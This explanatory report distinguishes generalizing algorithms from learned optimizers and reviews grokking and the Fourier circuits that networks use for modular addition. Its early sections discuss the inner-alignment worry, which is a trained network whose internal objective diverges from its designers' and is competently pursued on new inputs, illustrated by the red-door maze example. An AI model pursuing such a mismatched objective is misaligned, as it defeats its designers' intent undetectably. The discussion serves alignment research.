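# The Difference Between Generalizing Algorithms and Learned Optimizers in Neural Networks

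## What "optimizer" means for a trained network

A generalizing algorithm is a procedure that a neural network learns from examples and that also gives correct answers on cases outside those examples. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a network that has learned to search among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. A network can run an algorithm, even a very general one, without doing any such search. The difference matters in AI safety research because a network with an internal objective might pursue it competently in situations where it differs from what the network's designers want.

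### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, passes it through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps, and produces an output. The intermediate values are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. If the task is to choose from a fixed set of answers, the forward pass ends with a score for each answer, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit is normally the network's output.

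Nobody sets the weights by hand. Programmers choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and then run a procedure that adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly treats training as an optimization problem like any other, with the loss as the quantity to minimize and the network's parameters as the variables. The usual procedure is gradient descent. At each step it works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves them a little in that direction:

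$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for the step size.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples either by finding a rule or by storing the answers, so researchers keep some examples back and test on those. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, the task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on 3,830 of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the other 8,939 are the held-out data. A network that had only stored its 3,830 answers could only guess on the held-out pairs, and would be right about once in 113 tries.

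Held-out accuracy can show that a network has learned a rule, but not which one. To find the rule, researchers look inside the network for circuits, which are sets of weights and activations that together perform an identifiable computation. This is slow because gradient descent produces weights without any indication of what they do.

### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer in this debate. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

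The definition has three parts, and a system must satisfy all of them. It needs a space of options, meaning several candidates that it actually takes up in the course of its computation. It needs an objective, a standard that gives candidates their scores, and this standard has to sit inside the system, not just in the training code or in the mind of someone watching. Finally, the scores have to make the difference: the system selects a candidate because of how it scored. If $A$ is the set of options available in situation $s$, and $U$ is the objective, the ideal result is

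$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(s, a)$$

that is, the option with the highest score. Real optimizers often settle for something near it.

The formula describes the result but not the process, and the process determines whether a system is an optimizer. Suppose someone worked out the best option for every situation in advance and wrote the answers into a table. The table's outputs would satisfy the formula, but looking up an entry doesn't involve considering or scoring candidates. Hubinger and colleagues likewise hold that a model that separately stores the correct output for each input can never be a learned optimizer, however good its outputs are.

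Gradient descent meets the definition because it searches through possible weight settings for ones that lower the loss. So do programs that compare possible plans. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a neural network that qualifies. TreeQN is an agent that learns from rewards and estimates the value of each action by expanding a tree of predicted future states. Its designers built the tree search into the architecture, whereas the 2019 paper is about search that emerges from training without being built in.

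### Two optimizers and two objectives

If a trained network is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers to distinguish. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, which selects weights by their performance on the base objective, the loss or reward that the programmers chose. The network it produces may in turn select outputs by a criterion of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the second optimizer is one level below the first. Plainer names are "learned optimizer" and "internal objective". A learned optimizer is the whole trained network, not a small agent that has formed inside it.

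The base optimizer changes the network's weights during training, while the learned optimizer chooses outputs whenever the network runs. After training, the weights are fixed and the base objective has no direct effect on what the network does. It shaped the network earlier by favoring some weights over others, which guarantees only decent performance on the training data. Programmers write the base objective, but the internal objective is whatever training happened to find that worked.

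Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the possible mismatch with a thought experiment about a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. The base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

but a different objective gives identical scores throughout training:

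$$O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reaches something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue doors, in which case its objective matched the designers' all along. It may instead get lost, which is the ordinary kind of failure. The worrying case is an agent that finds its way just as reliably to the red objects, because it is still good at navigating mazes but is pursuing the wrong objective. Nothing in the training record would have distinguished it from an agent whose objective was to reach doors.

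The maze example shows how two objectives can agree on the training data and diverge later, but it does not establish that either agent is an optimizer. An agent that has a fixed habit of steering toward red and cannot compare routes could reach many of the same red objects.

### Structure, not behavior

Hubinger and colleagues define optimization by a system's internal structure, meaning the algorithm it runs, and not by its inputs and outputs. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no algorithm and considers no alternatives. A person did the optimizing earlier by searching through possible designs for one that would hold water, so the cap is *optimized* but is not an *optimizer*. They put image classifiers in the same category because gradient descent has tuned these networks to make few errors, but the finished network generally does not search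 for anything itself. They therefore distinguish the "behavioral objective", which an observer infers from behavior alone, from the internal objective.

Hubinger gave two reasons for this choice in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). First, two networks can behave identically on the training data even though one searches for outputs that serve an objective and the other runs a collection of heuristics, rules that map features of a situation directly to a response. Observing their behavior on that data can't distinguish them, yet they may act quite differently on new inputs. Second, gradient descent favors some internal structures over others, so estimating how often training produces optimizers requires knowing what internal structure an optimizer has.

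Hubinger gave OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, as an example of a doubtful case. It looked very much as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected because together they won games, with little search and no very coherent internal objective. When asked how many existing networks were learned optimizers, Hubinger answered "I have no idea", but suspected that most were not.

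Applying a structural definition requires reading the structure correctly. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, illustrated this with a deliberately misleading maze-solving program. Its variable "my_utility" holds a function that measures the length of a path, and its variable "my_maximizer" holds a function that *minimizes* whatever it receives. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger agreed that its real objective is the negative of the labelled one. Someone who finds a pattern of activations that resembles a goal could make the same mistake if they don't check how the rest of the network uses it.

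### The other "learned optimizer"

"Learned optimizer" has an older, separate use in machine learning, for a trained rule that updates the weights of *other* networks. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trace this research to work by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2016. Their own rule is a small neural network that replaces Adam, a standard hand-designed refinement of gradient descent. They trained it for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8 × 8 pixel images, and it then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. A more recent example, in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), has only 37,389 parameters.

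These systems are assigned the task of optimizing, and the user supplies the loss to reduce. Hubinger and colleagues exclude them for that reason. They focus on networks that are given some other task, such as getting through a maze, and end up optimizing because it helps with that task. From here on, this report uses "learned optimizer" only for networks of this kind.

### From generalization to optimization

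With the terms in place, the inference under dispute is easy to write down:

1. The network gives correct answers on inputs it never saw in training, so it did not just memorize.
2. Since it did not just memorize, it learned a general procedure.
3. Since it learned a general procedure, it is an optimizer.

The first two steps are fairly well supported, at least for small tasks with a clean held-out test. In messier cases, a network can memorize some examples and follow a rule on others. For modular addition, there is also direct evidence. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified a phase of training, after memorization, in which the network forms a circuit that generalizes.

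The third step does not follow as it stands. Column addition gives the right answer for numbers that nobody has added before, without listing candidate sums and scoring them. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces, whether or not it is an optimizer. It gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules for perfect play, so a network can master it without searching.

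People who connect the two ideas in print usually claim something weaker than step 3. In *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a December 2022 post, the pseudonymous writer orthonormal proposed that grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples, suggests how a powerful learned optimizer could emerge suddenly. A compact planning circuit might displace a bulky memorized policy, much as a compact rule displaces memorized sums. This is a claim about what training might favor, and it could be true even if the addition circuit does no search. A commenter, LawrenceC, replied that the grokking results do not supply such a mechanism, since grokking appears in setups that differ materially from the training of large language models. LawrenceC took grokking as a hint that simple general solutions often exist but need many parts of a network to line up before they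 work.

Step 3 is harder to judge because "optimizer" has no sharp meaning. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of the word, and that this, together with how little anyone could see inside neural networks, made it hard to tell whether a given model qualified. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objected that their 2019 wording covers only processes that select among candidates and leaves out control processes such as thermostats, which steer toward a target without comparing alternatives. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, asked whether even humans, who are supposed to be the model case, qualify, given that most human optimizing is implicit. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, did not require internal search and defined an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from many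 starting points, despite disturbances.

Under a definition as broad as Flint's, a system could count as an optimizer without having an internal objective. Calling a network an optimizer would then not be enough to raise the worry about the red doors, which depends on the network having an internal objective that can differ from the training objective. The narrower 2019 definition requires an internal objective, so the worry still applies. An investigator using that definition can also look in the weights for the candidates, the scores, and the point where the scores determine the output.

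## How training on a small task can produce a general rule

The best-studied cases of a network moving from stored answers to a general rule come from small arithmetic tasks. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in missing entries in tables that give the result of a binary operation, such as addition or division with remainders, for every pair of inputs. The network trained on a random part of the table and was tested on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol that showed neither its digits nor its place in the number order, so the network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations that contained it.

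In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network was close to perfect on its training examples in under 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on the other half until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect there. Power and colleagues named this late generalization "grokking".

The wait before the network generalized depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a task with permutations of five objects, when the network trained on roughly 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. With larger training sets, the training and validation accuracy curves stayed much closer together. On some tables, the networks did not generalize within the steps allowed. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorized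 the training examples, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

### The standard run

Many later studies also use modular addition, with different moduli. Nanda and colleagues used 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Here each epoch was a single weight update, because every update used the whole training set.

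The network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training pairs early in the run, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. Accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, roughly a quarter of the way through the run. The same thing happened from five different random starting points.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for an easier version of the task, with half of the pairs used for training. Averaged over seven runs, the network passed 99 percent accuracy on the training pairs at step 936 and on the held-out pairs at step 1,607. Each step is a weight update on 512 examples, not an epoch, but the shorter delay fits the earlier finding that more training data brings the training and held-out accuracy curves closer together.

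### Why the general rule replaces the stored answers

Accuracy cannot rise above 100 percent, but the loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached that ceiling. These experiments use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

$$-\log \frac{e^{o_{y^*}}}{\sum_y e^{o_y}}$$

where $o_y$ is the logit for answer $y$ and $y^*$ is the correct answer. The further the correct logit pulls ahead of the others, the closer the loss gets to zero, though it never arrives. Gradient descent therefore goes on increasing the logits of a network that already gets everything right, and the usual way to do so is to make the weights larger.

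Weight decay pushes the other way. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $\|\theta\|$ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, gets a similar effect by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step.

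*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking through two opposing pressures in training. The training loss favors larger logits, while weight decay favors smaller weights. A network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, each contributing to the logits. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit, even when every training answer is already correct. Generalization is delayed because the memorizing circuit forms faster.

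A memorizing circuit can be more efficient than a generalizing one when the training set is small. The memorizing circuit has to store another answer for each new training example, so it needs more weight norm as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit already handles the new example. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. They checked this reasoning on networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger norms to produce the same logits, while networks that relied on the generalizing circuit did not.

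The theory also led them to predict an effect that nobody had reported, which they call "ungrokking". They took networks that had already generalized perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to near zero, and this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. This is good evidence for the efficiency account because the subset contained no new or contradictory examples. It also means that a network can lose a general rule after learning it.

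This explanation relies on weight decay, but the million-step run of Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a weaker built-in tendency in the same direction. In other experiments, weight decay seems necessary. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization, the general name for weight decay and similar restraints. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular addition with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and scored zero on the test pairs. With a little weight decay, it learned both the rule and the wrong labels. With more, it learned only the rule, and with more still, it learned nothing. These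 results could be reconciled if training favors the general rule even without weight decay, but so slowly that most experiments end before this has much effect.

### Complexity rises and then falls

Weight norm is only a rough guide to how much information a network has stored. Small weights can still hold a lot of fine detail, and doubling every weight doubles the norm without adding information. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the information more directly. They started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of a compressed file puts an upper limit on it.

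Raw weights compress poorly because they are full of randomness left over from the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues simplified the weights as much as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result. They used the size of the compressed file as their measure of complexity.

Memorizing should score high on complexity, as a rough calculation shows. In the standard run, a list of the 3,830 training answers takes about $3{,}830 \times \log_2 113 \approx 26{,}000$ bits, while the instruction "add and take the remainder" stays the same length however many examples there are. As expected, measured complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they began to generalize. In networks without regularization, which never generalized, it rose and stayed high.

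DeMoss and colleagues connect their measure to a known limit on how badly a model can do on new data:

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta) + K + 2\log K}{2n}}$$

Here $E_{\text{new}}$ is the model's expected error on new examples, $E_{\text{train}}$ is its error on the $n$ training examples, $K$ is its complexity, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. A model that fits its training data and has a short description must therefore do fairly well on new data of the same kind. The bound applies to any procedure with a short description, whether or not the procedure involves search.

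### How long the delay lasts

Truong and colleagues turned the competition between large and small weights into a formula for the delay. At the moment of memorization the weights are large. Weight decay then shrinks them by a constant fraction per step until they are small enough for the general solution. In the runs with modulus 113, the squared norm fell from about 3,645 to about 390. Exponential shrinkage takes a time proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between start and finish, so

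$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

where $T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which the network memorizes and generalizes, $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights at memorization and after generalization, and $\eta$ is the step size. They varied the strength of weight decay on addition modulo 97, with ten runs per setting:

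| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Runs that generalized | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

In the middle of the range, stronger weight decay shortens the wait, as the formula implies. At the top, the penalty is so strong that the network never develops large weights to shrink. The runs at the bottom may have failed only because they were too short. They lasted 15,000 steps, and if the trend from the middle rows continued, a network with $\lambda = 0.01$ would need more than 100,000.

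The formula predicts the delay to the right order of magnitude, but not precisely. When Truong and colleagues tested it on 60 runs, its error averaged 35 percent, and it overestimated the delay in 57 of them. Shrinking weights may also be only part of the explanation. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 and saw the test loss drop sharply while the weight norm was still growing. In their account, weight decay was already removing unneeded components from each hidden unit during that stage, but became the dominant force only later.

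### Gradual change behind a sudden curve

The network changes gradually during training, although the sharp rise in test accuracy looks like a moment of insight. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished circuit represents numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies, so they could measure how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly, well before test accuracy jumped. The researchers divide training into memorization, formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what remains of the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup, after the general circuit has formed. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so a growing circuit has little effect on it until the circuit outweighs the memorized answers.

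Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found the structure even in networks that never generalize. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 units and were trained on addition modulo 97. In the hardest condition, 30 percent of the training labels were wrong. These networks fitted their training data, including the wrong labels, but scored 0.40 percent on the held-out pairs, which is worse than guessing.

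Swaroop then rebuilt each network from a small part of the information in its weights. A hidden unit has one weight for each possible value of the first number, one for each value of the second, and one for each possible answer. Each list of weights forms a rough wave when plotted in numerical order. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into regular waves, gives the strongest frequency in a list and its phase, meaning how far the wave is shifted. Swaroop kept only one frequency and three phases per unit. He replaced the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with perfect cosines, all of equal height. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8 percent.

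The improvement is possible because the output phase was already the sum of the two input phases, as addition requires. In the trained networks, irregular weights left over from memorization presumably obscured this pattern. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave only chance accuracy, so the procedure does not create the answer by itself, but it does supply clean wave shapes that the networks lacked. The result shows that the phases were present in the weights, but not that the networks were using them to answer correctly.

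Those networks never generalized, so the 95.8 percent figure does not describe a stage on the way to grokking. Swaroop's networks with correct labels provide a better test of timing. When they first reached 99 percent training accuracy, they scored 0.00 percent on held-out pairs, while their rebuilt versions scored 85.2 percent. Much of the solution was therefore in place by the time the networks had memorized the training pairs.

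*Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) measured how much each component of 12 transformers contributed to correct predictions just before and just after the transformers generalized. All the main components contributed more to the held-out answers after the transition, so one part of the network did not take over from another. Yang concludes that a circuit already spread across the network changes how it encodes the numbers.

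### Generalization without grokking

Not all models learn by grokking, whether they are large or small. In 15 runs on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are ones, Truong and colleagues saw no delay between learning the training examples and learning the general rule. The networks learned both together, or the rule slightly earlier. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. The delay therefore depends on the training conditions as well as the task.

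Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect less sudden improvement in realistic models. Modular addition has two distinct groups of circuits, one that forms quickly and memorizes and another that forms slowly and generalizes. A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. Its improvements would then happen at different times instead of in one sharp jump.

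### What the accuracy curves leave open

Varma and colleagues built a simulation to check their explanation of grokking, and it also illustrates why accuracy alone cannot identify the rule a network has learned. The simulation's "memorizing" and "generalizing" circuits were both fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, and the generalizing table contained the right answers to the test questions. The simulation still produced the typical grokking curves, even though nothing in it computed a sum or searched for one.

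Real networks can also reach the same accuracy with different algorithms. Swaroop trained some networks with tanh, a different nonlinear function, in their hidden units. They reached 99.6 percent on held-out pairs, about as good as the others. But when Swaroop rebuilt them with the method that had worked well on the others, the rebuilt versions scored 0.8 percent. The phases in the tanh networks followed a different relation, so these networks were running a somewhat different algorithm, which was revealed only by examining the weights.

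## The Fourier circuit for modular addition, step by step

Researchers have analyzed the weights most thoroughly in the transformer that adds modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues traced its computation from input to output and found that it adds by rotation. On a clock, an hour hand that starts at 10 and turns through 3 hours points to 1, because a full turn returns it to the same position. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a dial with 113 positions.

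### From two numbers to 113 scores

The network reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. Its first layer is a table that holds 128 weights for each number. After training, these weights place each number on several circles at once:

$$a \mapsto \left(\cos \omega_k a,\ \sin \omega_k a\right), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the modulus, and the frequency $k$ determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. They are one place apart around the dial at $k=1$ and 14 places apart at $k=14$. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

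The next task is to find the angle of $a+b$. The network holds sines and cosines, not the angles themselves, but two standard identities give the sine and cosine of a sum:

$$\cos \omega_k(a+b) = \cos \omega_k a \cos \omega_k b - \sin \omega_k a \sin \omega_k b$$

$$\sin \omega_k(a+b) = \sin \omega_k a \cos \omega_k b + \cos \omega_k a \sin \omega_k b$$

Both identities multiply a value that depends on $a$ by a value that depends on $b$. Most parts of a network only add up weighted inputs, but attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can also multiply. Each attention head computes a weight for $a$ and a weight for $b$, then multiplies each number's stored values by its weight. In this network the attention weights are waves in $a$ and $b$, so the result contains the products in the identities. Two of the four heads do this, for one frequency each, while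 the other two mainly make the waves larger. The products for the remaining frequencies must therefore come from the next layer, where 512 neurons each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero.

The last step compares the sum with each possible answer $c$, using one more identity:

$$\cos \omega_k(a+b-c) = \cos \omega_k(a+b)\cos \omega_k c + \sin \omega_k(a+b)\sin \omega_k c$$

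The values $\cos \omega_k c$ and $\sin \omega_k c$ do not depend on the input, so the network can store them as fixed weights, and the comparison becomes a weighted sum. Adding up the frequencies gives the logit:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$ and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines at different frequencies disagree and partly cancel.

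### Three plus five, modulo seven

A smaller dial makes the procedure easy to check by hand. Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=5$. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. The seven positions are about 51.4° apart, so at $k=1$ the number 3 sits at 154.3° and the number 5 at 257.1°. The identities give

$$\cos \omega_1(a+b) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.623$$

$$\sin \omega_1(a+b) = (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) \approx 0.782$$

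The angle with this cosine and sine is 51.4°, the position of the number 1.

There are only three different frequencies modulo 7, because $k=4$, 5 and 6 produce the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1. With all three at equal strength, the scores are as follows:

| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
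| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers all tie with a score of −0.5. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle balance around its center, so their cosines add up to zero. One cosine is 1, and the other six form three pairs of equal values, so those six add up to −1. Each wrong answer's score is the sum of one cosine from each pair, which is half of that total.

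### Why one frequency is not enough

With $k=1$ alone, the right answer in this example would score 1 and its neighbors 0.62. On a dial with 113 positions the neighbors are much closer, and the right answer leads by only

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{113} \approx 0.0015$$

Choosing a different single frequency doesn't help. Since 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers around the dial, and some wrong answer always lands next to the right one. At $k=14$, the answer that is off by 8 lands there, because $14 \times 8 = 112$, one place short of a full turn.

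Using several frequencies helps because each one gives high scores to a different set of wrong answers. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, where it is almost opposite the right answer on the circle. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961) but clearly negative at frequency 52. With all five of the network's frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.59.

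The wider margin also lets the network use smaller weights. To put the right answer's logit 10 points ahead of all the others, a single wave would need a strength of about 6,500, while five waves would need a strength of about 4 each. Weight decay therefore strongly discourages using a single wave.

### Testing the account on the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights. Of the 56 frequencies possible modulo 113, only six were noticeably present in the table of number weights, and later layers made significant use of five. The weights that connect the neurons to the logits are built almost entirely from ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 percent of the size of the weights.

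Many procedures that use periodic numbers would likely produce waves in the weights, so the activations provide a more specific test. The researchers measured the neurons' combined activity along each of the ten patterns for every pair of inputs. For each pattern, a single wave in $a+b$ accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation. The full logit formula has only five adjustable strengths, yet it accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logits across all 12,769 pairs, each with 113 logits.

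They then altered the trained network to see which parts it depended on, a method called ablation. The loss of the unaltered network was about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten patterns between neurons and logits | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
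| Remove the ten patterns and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten patterns the network does worse than guessing. Removing everything except those patterns made the network slightly better, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also found versions of it in two-layer transformers and with the moduli 53 and 109. The formula fit some networks less well. It accounted for only 64 percent of the variation in the logits of one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, and for 71 to 74 percent in three networks trained with a light form of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

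The method does not depend on the transformer design either. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. The network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and has no attention, used six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4 percent or higher. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100 percent after two, then fell to 87.3, 28.3 and 6.2 percent, and finally to chance.

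### The clock and the pizza

Removing a frequency damages any method that uses it, so these ablations do not show how a network combines the two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method of Nanda and colleagues the "clock". They found a second method in a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, so that attention could no longer multiply anything.

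This network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{\omega_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The sign of the factor in front determines which side of the center the midpoint is on. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite sectors of the disc, like slices of a pizza.

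To find the slice, the network has to ignore the sign and double the half-angle. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero needs only one partner to compute an absolute value, so this is much easier for ordinary layers than multiplication. The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos \omega_k(a+b-c)$$

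The clock formula lacks the first factor, which matters when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face. Their midpoint is the center, where all the slices meet, so the pizza method gives almost no information about the answer.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness with networks that add modulo 59. The logit of the right answer depended strongly on the gap between $a$ and $b$ in the network with constant attention, but not in a standard transformer. They also restricted the first network's number weights to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The network was right 32.8 percent of the time with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. Pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so extra circles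 correct most of the errors.

Next, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously between constant and normal. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza and those with strong attention mostly the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention before the clock became more common. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more capable but does less for attention. Networks near the boundary may run the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

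Many of their networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100 percent accuracy, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. For those with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may still have relied on waves, but Zhong and colleagues left identifying their algorithms to later work.

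### How noisy neurons add up to a clean answer

The formulas above describe whole layers and do not explain what a single neuron contributes. He and colleagues worked this out for their modulo-23 network, which has no attention. For this part of their study they trained it on all the pairs, because they wanted to understand the finished mechanism. Each of its 512 neurons settles on one frequency, and the phase of its output weights is twice the phase $\phi$ of its input weights. If the neuron squares its input, which makes the algebra simpler, its contribution to the logit of answer $c$ is proportional to

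$$\cos^2\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos \omega_k(a+b-c) + 2\cos(\omega_k c + 2\phi) + \cos(\omega_k(a+b+c) + 4\phi)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. Across the network, the phases at each frequency are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise terms cancel when the contributions are added. Four neurons with phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° would be enough to cancel both terms exactly. He et al. compare this to a majority vote, in which individually unreliable votes produce a reliable result.

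The factor in front remains, and it carries the weakness of the pizza. Even with every frequency present and perfectly even phases, He and colleagues prove that the logits have smaller false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. The sum of 3 and 5 modulo 7 shows the effect. The doubles are 6 and 10, and 10 leaves a remainder of 3, so the false peaks should be at 6 and 3. Scores can be compared only within a column:

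| Answer $c$ | Clock | Pizza | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.47 | −1 |
| **1** | **3** | **1.75** | **2.5** |
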